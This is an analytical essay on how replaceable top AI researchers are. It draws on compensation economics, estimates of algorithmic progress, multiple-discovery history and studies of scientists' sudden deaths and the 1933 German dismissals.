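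Anthropic was much smaller in 2025, spending about $4.1 billion on research compute by Epoch AI's estimate. To be worth an extra $100 million to a lab of that size, a researcher would have to be 2.4 per cent better than the replacement, or about eight days of progress. The same offer therefore implies a larger gap in ability when it comes from a smaller lab.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain, but the exact rate makes little difference here. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it was about fourfold a year, which would reduce the 1.7 days to 1.3. A 0.5 per cent gain would equal 2.6 days of progress if the rate were twofold, and less than one day if it were tenfold.

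Pricing the gain at the average cost of compute may understate its value to the lab. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include $5 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. When a lab rents extra chips at high prices, anyone who reduces the number it needs saves it more than the average price suggests.

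Even a lead of a day or two can be valuable when sales are growing fast. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. At that rate of growth, bringing every sale forward by 1.7 days would add about $100 million to one quarter's revenue. This is an upper limit, because a small technical lead would not bring all of a company's sales forward, and it is revenue, not profit. But it helps explain why a lab might pay a great deal for an advance that few people outside would notice.

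A small research advantage may become even more valuable. OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $133 billion a year. If 40 per cent of that went to research, the same 0.5 per cent advantage would be worth about $270 million a year, though it would still amount to less than two days of progress.

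### Could the true gap be much larger?

A $100 million offer shows only that the buyer values the gap between the researcher and a replacement at $100 million or more. The buyer might consider that price a bargain because it believes the researcher would make its compute 5 per cent more productive, which would be worth $1 billion a year.

Competition makes this less likely. If two labs with $20 billion budgets both believed that someone would bring a 5 per cent gain, each should keep bidding until the pay approached $1 billion a year. No reported offer comes close. Even the disputed package for Andrew Tulloch was worth at most $250 million a year, equivalent to a 1.25 per cent gain or about four days. At the same budget, a gain of less than 0.4 per cent would justify paying $75 million a year.

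This is only weak evidence against larger gaps. Bidding pushes pay up to a person's full value only if several labs can recognise that value, but a researcher's best work may be secret. Researchers also turn down money because they like their colleagues or believe in a lab's mission, so an employer may keep someone for much less than a rival would pay. Labs may also limit their offers because other employees would ask for more if one person got an enormous salary.

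An offer may also reflect a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose a recruit has a 1 per cent chance of making the lab's compute 50 per cent more productive than the replacement would, and a 99 per cent chance of doing only as well as the replacement. The expected value is 1 per cent of $10 billion, again $100 million a year. The lab would be right to make the offer even though it would probably get nothing extra for its money. The expected progress is 1 per cent of 135 days, or 1.35 days, close to the 1.7 days from a guaranteed gain of 0.5 per cent. The average effect of taking the job is therefore similar in the two cases, although most recruits hired for a small chance of a large gain would turn out to have been replaceable.

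### Paying too much

Labs may also be wrong about what people are worth. Suppose a researcher would be worth $65 million to any of five labs, and each lab's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $30 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five will typically be about $100 million. If every lab bids its estimate, the lab that overestimated most wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. Careful bidders allow for it by offering less than their estimates, but a lab that urgently needs a team may not. An outside bidder also knows less about a researcher than the current employer does, so if that employer makes no effort to keep the researcher, the bidder may be overestimating them.

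Research on chief executives suggests that boards often misjudge them. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) studied how companies' share prices changed when a chief executive died. The timing of most deaths has little to do with how the company is doing, so the price change reflects what investors think of the executive compared with a successor. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they report that the average reaction to 449 deaths between 1980 and 2012 was small, but many deaths caused large falls and many others large rises. Shareholders apparently thought that some of these executives were overpaid or in the wrong job. The reactions also predicted how the companies performed afterwards, so they were not just noise.

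This directly challenges the claim that no company would pay so much without good reason, because companies did pay people whose loss their own shareholders welcomed. Researchers may be easier to judge than chief executives, because a lab can test their methods and compare the results, but outsiders often can't tell who in a large team deserves the credit.

One generous bidder can raise pay for everyone. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if a tenth of companies wanted to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives would double. The generous companies take the best people, and every company that loses out bids more for the next best. If a tenth of companies wanted to pay half as much, pay would fall by only 9 per cent. Meta's 2025 campaign could therefore have raised pay at other labs even if researchers' abilities, and those labs' opinions of them, had not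 changed.

Paying in shares may have a similar effect. Gabaix and Landier discuss evidence that some boards treated stock options as cheap because granting them required no cash and, at the time, was not recorded as an expense. If every other company underestimates the cost of pay by half, pay doubles, and a company that knows the true cost must also double its pay to keep the same executive. Anthropic now records stock compensation as an expense, which makes that mistake harder, but a lab short of cash may still give up shares more readily than cash.

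In all these cases, the gap could be real but smaller than the price suggests. Someone who judges their own importance by an offer should consider that the highest bidder may simply have been the most optimistic.

### Keeping someone from a rival

A lab can gain by hiring someone even if it has little use for their work, because the hire keeps them from working for a rival. Suppose a researcher would add $40 million a year more to the lab's results than a replacement would. At a rival, the same researcher would produce improvements that cost the lab $60 million a year in lost customers. The lab could reasonably pay the researcher up to $100 million a year more than the replacement, although only $40 million of that would be for research it expects to use.

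Hiring a researcher to keep them from a rival makes sense only if the rival would struggle to find someone equally good. An offer made for this reason therefore does imply that the researcher is hard for a lab to replace, but part of the gap it reflects is the one the rival would be left with. The hire could even be a loss for the field, because the researcher might have achieved more elsewhere. This may have been part of Google's motive for its Windsurf deal, which kept the team away from OpenAI.

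### Buying what a rival has learned

A researcher who leaves a leading lab knows which experiments worked there and which failed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released. Most of the other $4.5 billion went on experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Epoch AI notes that if exploration makes up most of the cost, a competitor that learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original amount. A recruit who helped another lab avoid 5 per cent of that $4.5 billion would save it $225 million.

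Trade secret law limits what such a recruit can pass on. Taking code or documents is an obvious breach, and a former employer may also sue over confidential methods the recruit remembers. The recruit may still use general skill and experience, but these are hard to separate from confidential knowledge, especially when the useful knowledge is that an approach is not worth trying.

The gap is real for the buyer, because an equally able person who had never worked at the rival could not offer the same savings. But dozens of the recruit's former colleagues might know the same things, so the gap depends more on where the person has worked than on how good they are. It also shrinks quickly as methods change and the recruit shares what they know with the new team. The rival still has the knowledge after the recruit leaves. The move itself does not improve the field's most advanced methods, although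 a lab that catches up may push the leaders to go faster.

### Attracting others and reassuring investors

Some people are worth hiring because others will follow them. A well-known researcher may bring former colleagues and make it easier to recruit students who want to learn from that researcher. If hiring one such person saved a lab $5 million on each of 20 other recruits, the savings alone would justify a $100 million offer.

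Fame can exceed ability. Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by less than their success suggests. The economist Moshe Adler argued in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) that people can become stars without being more talented than others. Audiences enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with friends, so they benefit from following artists who are already popular, and early luck can decide who those are. Researchers choosing where to work have similar reasons to join someone well known, because they want colleagues who will attract other good people.

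A famous researcher who attracts others to a lab is worth more to it than a replacement who doesn't, even if the famous researcher's own work is no better. The difference to the field is probably much smaller, since most of those recruits would otherwise have done similar work at another lab. It would be larger if the famous researcher drew people in from outside AI or helped a team do better work together than its members could separately.

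A company may also want to show investors that it is serious about AI, or keep them from panicking when someone leaves. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, and a fall of just 0.01 per cent from that would be almost $100 million. Paying to avoid such a fall is rational if investors believe the person matters, even if they are wrong. This is the only reason to pay a large sum that requires no gap in the person's work at any level.

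### From the lab to the field

If a lab is reasonably well informed and is paying for one person alone, its offer can show roughly what that researcher is worth to the lab at the time, but not how much the field would lose without them. Two labs may each be willing to pay $100 million for the same researcher, but the field's output barely changes if that person moves from one to the other.

How much a gain advances the field also depends on how widely it spreads. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a 0.5 per cent improvement stayed inside a lab with 12.5 per cent of the total, the world's AI compute would become about 0.06 per cent more productive. At a threefold improvement per year, that is about five hours of progress. The figure would be larger if it covered only the best-resourced frontier developers, because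 together they probably used less than half of the world's compute. If progress is measured by the capability of the single best model, an improvement at the leading lab counts in full, as 1.7 days of progress.

An offer can also greatly understate a researcher's effect on the field. A lab pays for the benefits it expects to keep, but other labs may learn a useful idea from a publication or from people who change jobs. If every lab adopts the idea, the total benefit could be many times what the first employer gained, but the extra would not raise that employer's bid. A researcher who discovers such an idea may therefore matter much more to the field than their pay suggests, unless someone else would soon have found it.

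## How much of AI progress depends on particular people?

A researcher can deserve most of the credit for an advance and still make little difference to when the field gets it. Newton and Leibniz each earned full credit for calculus, but mathematics would have had it at about the same time if either one had never worked on it. There is better evidence on how concentrated the credit is than on how long the field would have waited without a particular researcher.

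### The skew in scientific output

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of each author in an index of chemical research, and did the same for contributors to a history of physics. The number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Under this rule, now called Lotka's law, about 60 per cent of authors publish only once. If the most prolific author has 100 papers, the 6 per cent of authors with ten or more write about 45 per cent of all papers.

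Lotka counted papers without weighing their importance and credited each joint paper only to its senior author, which overstates the output of people who run large groups. Early success also attracts resources, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968. At a frontier lab, the scarce resource is research compute. A researcher whose first project works gets more chips, runs more experiments and so produces more results. Someone else with the same chips would have produced some of those results, so output is probably more unequal than ability.

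### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

Algorithmic progress is also lopsided, at least in pretraining. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

They began with small models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the modern design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. This was less than the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlapped.

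Most of the missing gain appeared in a comparison of two designs at increasing scale. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word after another. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes the words of a passage in parallel during training. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending both trends to the amount of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

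The other large gain came from dividing compute differently. A developer with a fixed budget can train a bigger model or train a smaller one on more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for this choice in January 2020, but it favoured big models too heavily. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in March 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the gain from each change at 2023 levels of compute. The shares are ratios of logarithms, so the transformer's is ln 352 / ln 3,360.

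| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the division of compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **All changes together** | **about 3,360-fold** | **100%** |

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the 2023 estimates are for about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. When the researchers raised or lowered the assumed difference between the two curves by 25 per cent, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. LSTMs might also have done better if engineers had spent years learning to scale them, as they did with transformers. The 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total,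 which leaves out better training data and everything since 2023.

AI progress may depend heavily on data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that crossed model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. Six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better designs. The oldest design they tested, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so this fits the finding that later changes to the design added little. Improving data mostly means gathering text, filtering it and testing which filters help. Many people can share that work, and it depends less on a single brilliant idea.

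Their models were small too, and small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the design work, since much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down. Preventing these failures lets a lab use more compute, a benefit that a measure of efficiency at a fixed budget does not include.

### From inventions to inventors

Eight people wrote the transformer paper. A footnote lists them as equal contributors, in random order, and describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing word-by-word processing with attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh each word against the others. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models. Noam Shazeer, whom Google rehired in the Character.AI deal, proposed the form of attention used in the design. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a translation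 system in 2014.

The transformer paper has eight authors and the Chinchilla paper has 22. Together, they account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which makes progress look more concentrated than it was. The transformer gave a 352-fold gain in 2023 only because companies had spent years buying more compute. At the scale of the smallest experiments, the gain was less than a tenth of that. Engineers who built the clusters and executives who paid for them created much of the value that this accounting assigns to the transformer paper's eight authors.

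The spending may also have prompted the inventions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, anyone else with a growing budget would have been searching for the same kind of method.

The credits for finished models, by contrast, list many people. OpenAI named 21 "foundational" contributors to o1, its first reasoning model, at the top of a much longer list. DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model released a few months later, lists nearly 200 people, 18 of them as core contributors. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors.

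The length of a list of contributors or inventors doesn't show how much each person mattered. If a training run needs 200 pieces of work, each from a different person, and fails if any piece is missing, then everyone's work is necessary. But how much a person's absence would matter depends on how quickly someone else could do that work.

### How much better is the best researcher's judgement?

Because compute is scarce, frontier labs value research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same compute.

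The usual estimate of how much research taste varies comes from a very small survey. For *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare a version of their company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first, including a 3.25-fold difference from choosing experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed fourfold before seeing the answers. Because a real company already employs some of its best people, they estimated that raising everyone else to that level would make its research only about 2.5 times faster.

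Nearly all of this is judgement. Nobody has run a lab where every researcher is as good as the best one, and the two forecasters surveyed only eight acquaintances, who are not a representative sample. Their later model assumes that taste is log-normally distributed and puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median, again based mostly on surveys. They say that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

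Even if a top researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median, the effect of hiring one depends on how many experiments they control. Suppose that everyone else at a lab has median taste and that the lab's progress is proportional to the average quality of the experiments it chooses. If the runner-up for the post is 0.3 standard deviations behind on a logarithmic scale, about the gap that Wiblin found in large pools with a bell-curve spread, the runner-up's taste is about 3.26 times the median.

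| Share of the lab's experiments the person chooses | Lab's gain over a median researcher | Lab's gain over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 27% | 3.6% |

A researcher who is one of a thousand with equal influence hardly changes the lab's results, however good their research taste. Someone who directs 1 per cent of the experiments improves those results by about 0.4 per cent compared with the next-best candidate. At a lab with a $20 billion research budget, that gain is roughly enough to justify offers as large as Meta's largest. A research chief who directs a tenth of the experiments is worth about eight times as much, but much of that value comes from the position, because a successor will also direct a tenth of the experiments.

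Some evidence suggests that experienced researchers have similar tastes. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from pairs of proposals for safety research. Where a second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, the two researchers agreed on which was better 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Only 50 of the 92 pairs allowed this comparison, and choosing between written proposals is easier than thinking of a good one. But if the result holds more widely, the runner-up for a research job would usually back the same project as the first choice. They would differ on perhaps one decision in six, which would matter much more if those decisions were the expensive ones.

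### Most discoveries happen more than once

Merton thought that the great majority of discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), he reported on 264 cases in which scientists had made the same discovery independently. Of these, 179 involved two scientists, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. He argued that other scientists would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if publication had not stopped them first. Scientists usually drop a project when they read that someone has beaten them. Their constant fear of being beaten suggests they know that others could soon make the same discovery.

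Merton still considered great scientists important. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Somebody else reached the same result each time, but it took many different people to match what Kelvin did alone. On this view, a genius's work would eventually get done without them, but it would take many people. A lab that loses such a person has to find several others, even if no single result depended on that person.

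Multiple discoveries don't prove that every discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Two people reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three people in about 61, close to the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries that Merton counted. But about 368 apples have only one person reaching for them, and another 368 have nobody. Chance could therefore produce as many multiples as Merton found even if a large share of discoveries each depended on one person.

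In this model, the probability that nobody else finds a given idea is *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of people searching per idea. That probability is 37 per cent with one searcher per idea and 5 per cent with three. In practice, researchers crowd around problems that look promising, which makes rediscovery more likely for fashionable ideas and less likely for neglected ones.

### How soon did the second group arrive?

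Several AI advances have a first and a second group with known dates.

| Advance | First | Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on graphics chips wins a major image-recognition contest | Swiss lab IDSIA, August 2011 | University of Toronto, autumn 2012 | About 14 months |
| Formulas predicting how error falls as models and data grow | Baidu, December 2017 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | 22 months |
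| Language model with at least 175 billion parameters, all used for every word | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months |
| Public model trained to reason at length before answering | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 10 weeks |

The later groups generally knew about the earlier work, so not all of these are independent rediscoveries. Huawei, for example, had learned from GPT-3 that a model that large was worth building. The table measures how quickly a capable group can match a known result, which is usually faster than it could have achieved that result first.

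Scaling laws, the formulas for predicting error, are hard to credit to a single lab. Baidu's researchers published first, but OpenAI's January 2020 paper is much better known, and OpenAI acted on it by training GPT-3 within months. Several groups had found the regularity by then, but far fewer people were willing to risk a company's compute on it. The decision to do so may have affected the pace of AI progress more than the discovery did, yet it is missing from accounts that cover only who discovered what.

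The transformer has no row in the table because nobody independently published an equivalent design. But five weeks before the transformer paper appeared, a team at Facebook working on the same problem published a translation system that also avoided word-by-word processing, by a different method. Once the transformer was public, everyone could use it, so nobody can know how long someone else would have taken to invent it. Its eight authors may have saved the field a few months or several years.

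### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the clearest test, because many labs had the means to build one. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, having trained it with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. OpenAI published charts showing that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but it hid the model's full reasoning and kept the details of the method secret.

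| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

Five other companies had a reasoning model within six months. The models varied in quality, but DeepSeek's full R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model, and a paper describing how it had trained them.

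OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and DeepSeek said it had not copied the models' reasoning. But DeepSeek was already pursuing the idea. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical problem-solving. If OpenAI's team had never existed, DeepSeek or someone else would probably still have built a reasoning model. The wait would have been longer than ten weeks, because nobody would have shown them that the approach worked, but it is hard to believe it would have lasted many years.

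### How far behind are the followers?

The usual measure of the gap between labs is how many months a follower takes to match a leader's abilities. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged four months from January 2026, slightly more than an earlier estimate of three.

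Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open-model developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber abilities as of October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a shorter lag using a single index of many tests. By mid-2026, open models were reaching new levels on that index about two to three and a half months after closed models.

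That last source finds its widest gap, nearly ten months, at DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap at R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, an ordinary language model, and released one month later. DeepSeek's chips and staff cannot have changed much in a month. DeepSeek was many months behind in general ability but had nearly caught up on one new method, so a lab's average lag is a poor guide to how soon it will reproduce a particular idea.

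Lags between countries also depend on factors other than ideas. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lab that knows what to do may still wait months for enough chips, so the lag can overstate how long the rest of the field would need to replace a missing idea. It can also understate that time, because a follower can copy a leader's published methods and a lab working alone cannot.

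The number of groups following a leading lab matters as much as how far behind they are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If five groups work independently, and each is equally likely to find a method at any time and would take two and a half years on average, the first will find it in about six months on average. With 20 groups, that average falls to about six weeks. But groups that all read the same papers and copy the same leader are not independent, and dozens of them may overlook the same idea.

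### How methods travel

A published paper lets other labs start from the result. Open weights let them examine and adapt a finished model, as thousands of developers did with R1. But labs leave much out of their papers, partly to protect secrets and partly because nobody has written it down. The sociologist Harry Collins found an extreme case in the 1970s when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and each needed contact with someone who had already built one.

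AI researchers in China call this kind of knowledge a recipe. It covers the model's size, the data mixture, the order of the training stages and many small tricks, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 华尔街见闻 article on the contest for AI staff. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so rivals want people who already know the recipe.

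The article gives two examples. Zhou Chang, who had worked on models of images and text at Alibaba, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in the second half of 2024 for a package reportedly worth at least 10 million yuan. The article credits Zhou with a rapid breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's successful video model, Seedance. Cheng Yean, a core contributor to two models at the start-up Zhipu, moved to its rival Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as an author on the report on Moonshot's K3. Cheng worked mainly on training models for coding tasks, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths. Both accounts rely largely on industry insiders, who can see that a model improved after someone arrived but can't easily tell how much of the improvement that person caused.

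Each time a researcher changes labs, more people learn the methods they bring, which makes that researcher easier to replace. The article compares this to a chef changing restaurants, after which the dish is soon on every menu, no restaurant keeps its lead for long, and cooking improves everywhere. Some candidates reveal their current team's methods even earlier, in job interviews.

A secret method spreads to rivals faster when more people know it. Suppose each person who understands the method has a 15 per cent chance of joining a rival in any year. If 20 people know it, the first will leave after about four months on average. If only two know it, the average wait is more than three years. Methods that need large teams therefore spread sooner, and knowledge that stays scarce tends to be held by very few people.

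An employee told the reporters that ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that if a competitor hires one away, the other can carry on. Poorer labs can't afford to do this. Researchers at a rich lab may therefore be replaceable because their employer has paid for a second team that can do their work.

When a lab hides a method instead of publishing it, rivals keep looking for it, and several may find it separately. These duplicated searches waste compute, but they also make the field less dependent on any one lab's researchers. Each lab, however, depends more on its own researchers when it can no longer learn methods from other labs' papers.

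### Large credit, small delay

Suppose a researcher makes four advances a year, and each makes AI training 10 per cent more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, each advance equals 32 days of progress, and the four together equal 127 days. A fair historian would credit this person with about a third of the field's progress.

Now suppose that someone else would have made each advance three months later. At any moment the field has only one advance that it would otherwise lack, because the researcher makes one every three months and the others catch up at the same rate. The field is therefore 32 days ahead of where it would have been. The lead doesn't grow however long the researcher works, and it disappears within three months of their last advance. In general:

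**Field's lead = advances per year × delay before someone else makes each one × progress from each advance**

| Delay before someone else makes each advance | Advances the field has early | Field's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 32 days |
| 1 year | 4 | 127 days |
| 3 years | 12 | 380 days |

The researcher gets the same credit in every row, but the effect on the field is twelve times as large in the last row as in the first. In each row, the lead takes as long to build up as the delay. The calculation assumes that advances are independent, so it understates the loss if a missing result delays later work, and overstates it if researchers notice the gap and hurry to fill it.

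Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At a threefold improvement a year, that is about two years of progress. OpenAI's team deserves credit for getting there first, but if rivals would have done it a year later, removing the team would have delayed the gain by only a year.

Some advances would have taken much longer without particular people. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake about how to divide compute went uncorrected for 26 months, although thousands of people had read their paper and labs were spending millions of dollars following its advice. Hoffmann and colleagues then published the correct rule, which they had established by training more than 400 models. Few groups could afford such a check, and most of those that could had other plans for their chips. A researcher who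 had persuaded a lab to run it in 2020 could have brought the correction forward by more than a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from the correction was 3.7-fold by 2023.

Progress on unfashionable ideas can be delayed even longer, because few people work on them. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and a handful of groups kept the research going. Once graphics chips were fast enough, two of those groups won image-recognition contests about a year apart. Either group could probably have replaced the other, but progress might have come much later if both had given up.

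The same could happen inside today's labs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods that work well at large scale may look unimpressive in small tests, and that some could even make small models worse. Researchers relying on small tests would then all reject the same good idea. Finding it would take someone who had enough influence to get a large share of a lab's compute and was willing to ignore the early results. If only one such person believed in the idea, no other group would be a few months behind.

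## What do studies of sudden losses of scientists and key staff show?

Economists have used unexpected deaths and political purges to study how losing a scientist, inventor or ordinary employee affects the people around them. These events come close to an experiment that nobody can run deliberately, in which a productive person is removed. They test replaceability more directly than knowing who made an advance, which doesn't show how much later it would have come without that person.

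### Why resignations mislead

People choose when to resign, so a lab's results after a resignation are a poor measure of the person's value. Many leave because a project is already failing. If a leader quits because they foresee an unavoidable 20 per cent fall in their team's output, an observer would blame the whole fall on the departure. Conversely, someone who finishes a project and trains a successor before leaving will seem easier to replace than they were.

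An unexpected death avoids both problems, because its timing has nothing to do with how the work was going. So does a mass dismissal for reasons unrelated to research. But output also changes as people age and as fields grow, so economists compare those who lost a colleague with similar people who did not. They call this method difference-in-differences:

**Effect of the loss = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group**

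If a scientist's co-authors go from an average of 10 papers a year before the scientist's death to 9.5 after it, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 10.3, the death reduced the co-authors' output by an average of 0.8 papers a year, which is their 0.5 decline plus the comparison group's 0.3 increase.

### Co-authors and co-inventors

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. All came from a group of about 10,000, roughly the top 5 per cent of the profession by measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. The 112 had 5,267 co-authors on medical school faculties, an average of 47 each. The economists matched nearly every co-author with a scientist of similar career age and publication record whose own star collaborator was still alive.

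After a star scientist's death, co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent compared with that of matched scientists, weighting each paper by how often its journal is cited. Part of the fall was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, and without those it was about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the co-authors were still using the star's last ideas and their existing grants. Their output showed no sign of recovery.

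A 5 per cent loss across 47 co-authors equals the output of about two and a half average co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The 5 per cent is what remained after the co-authors had found whatever new partners they could.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, though they called the case for this circumstantial. The quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost roughly a tenth more of their output than the others. Sharing an institution with the star made no clear difference. Interrupted projects explained little, since the average pair had last published together nine years earlier, and recent collaborators fared only slightly worse than the rest. Losing a well-connected patron didn't seem to explain the decline either, because output fell no further when the star had sat on a committee that awarded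 grants.

Corporate research is closer to the work of an AI lab. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died young. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues reports 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4 per cent less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15 per cent.

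Most of these inventors were not stars, so exceptional talent can't explain the 15 per cent. Jaravel and colleagues also ruled out disruption at the firm and the loss of guidance from someone more senior as the main causes. The effect came from close-knit teams and reflected their experience of working together, which makes a partnership more valuable over time. A replacement could therefore be as able as the person who died and still contribute less for years. Some of the gap between an established researcher and a replacement comes from this shared experience, and that part is a poor measure of the researcher's talent.

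### What happened to German science after 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to measure what different groups lost.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies doctoral students in mathematics. By the end of 1934, German universities under the Nazi government had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18 per cent. Those 41 had written 31 per cent of the professors' papers in leading journals, and 47 per cent when weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

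Waldinger used records of all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938 to compare students in the departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not. The table shows how much a student gained when faculty quality, measured by the professors' average citations, was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Gain from a better faculty |
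|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any later citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large and lasted for the students' whole careers. Most dismissed professors left Germany quickly and could not continue supervising from abroad.

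By contrast, Waldinger found no sign that the professors who kept their jobs became less productive after losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones. His *Peer effects in science* (2011) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. A 2009 version of the paper reported the same result for colleagues in the same specialty, such as the theoretical physicists within one department. But it also found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. Waldinger left the co-author result out of the published summary, so it deserves less weight, but it is consistent with the American evidence on co-authors.

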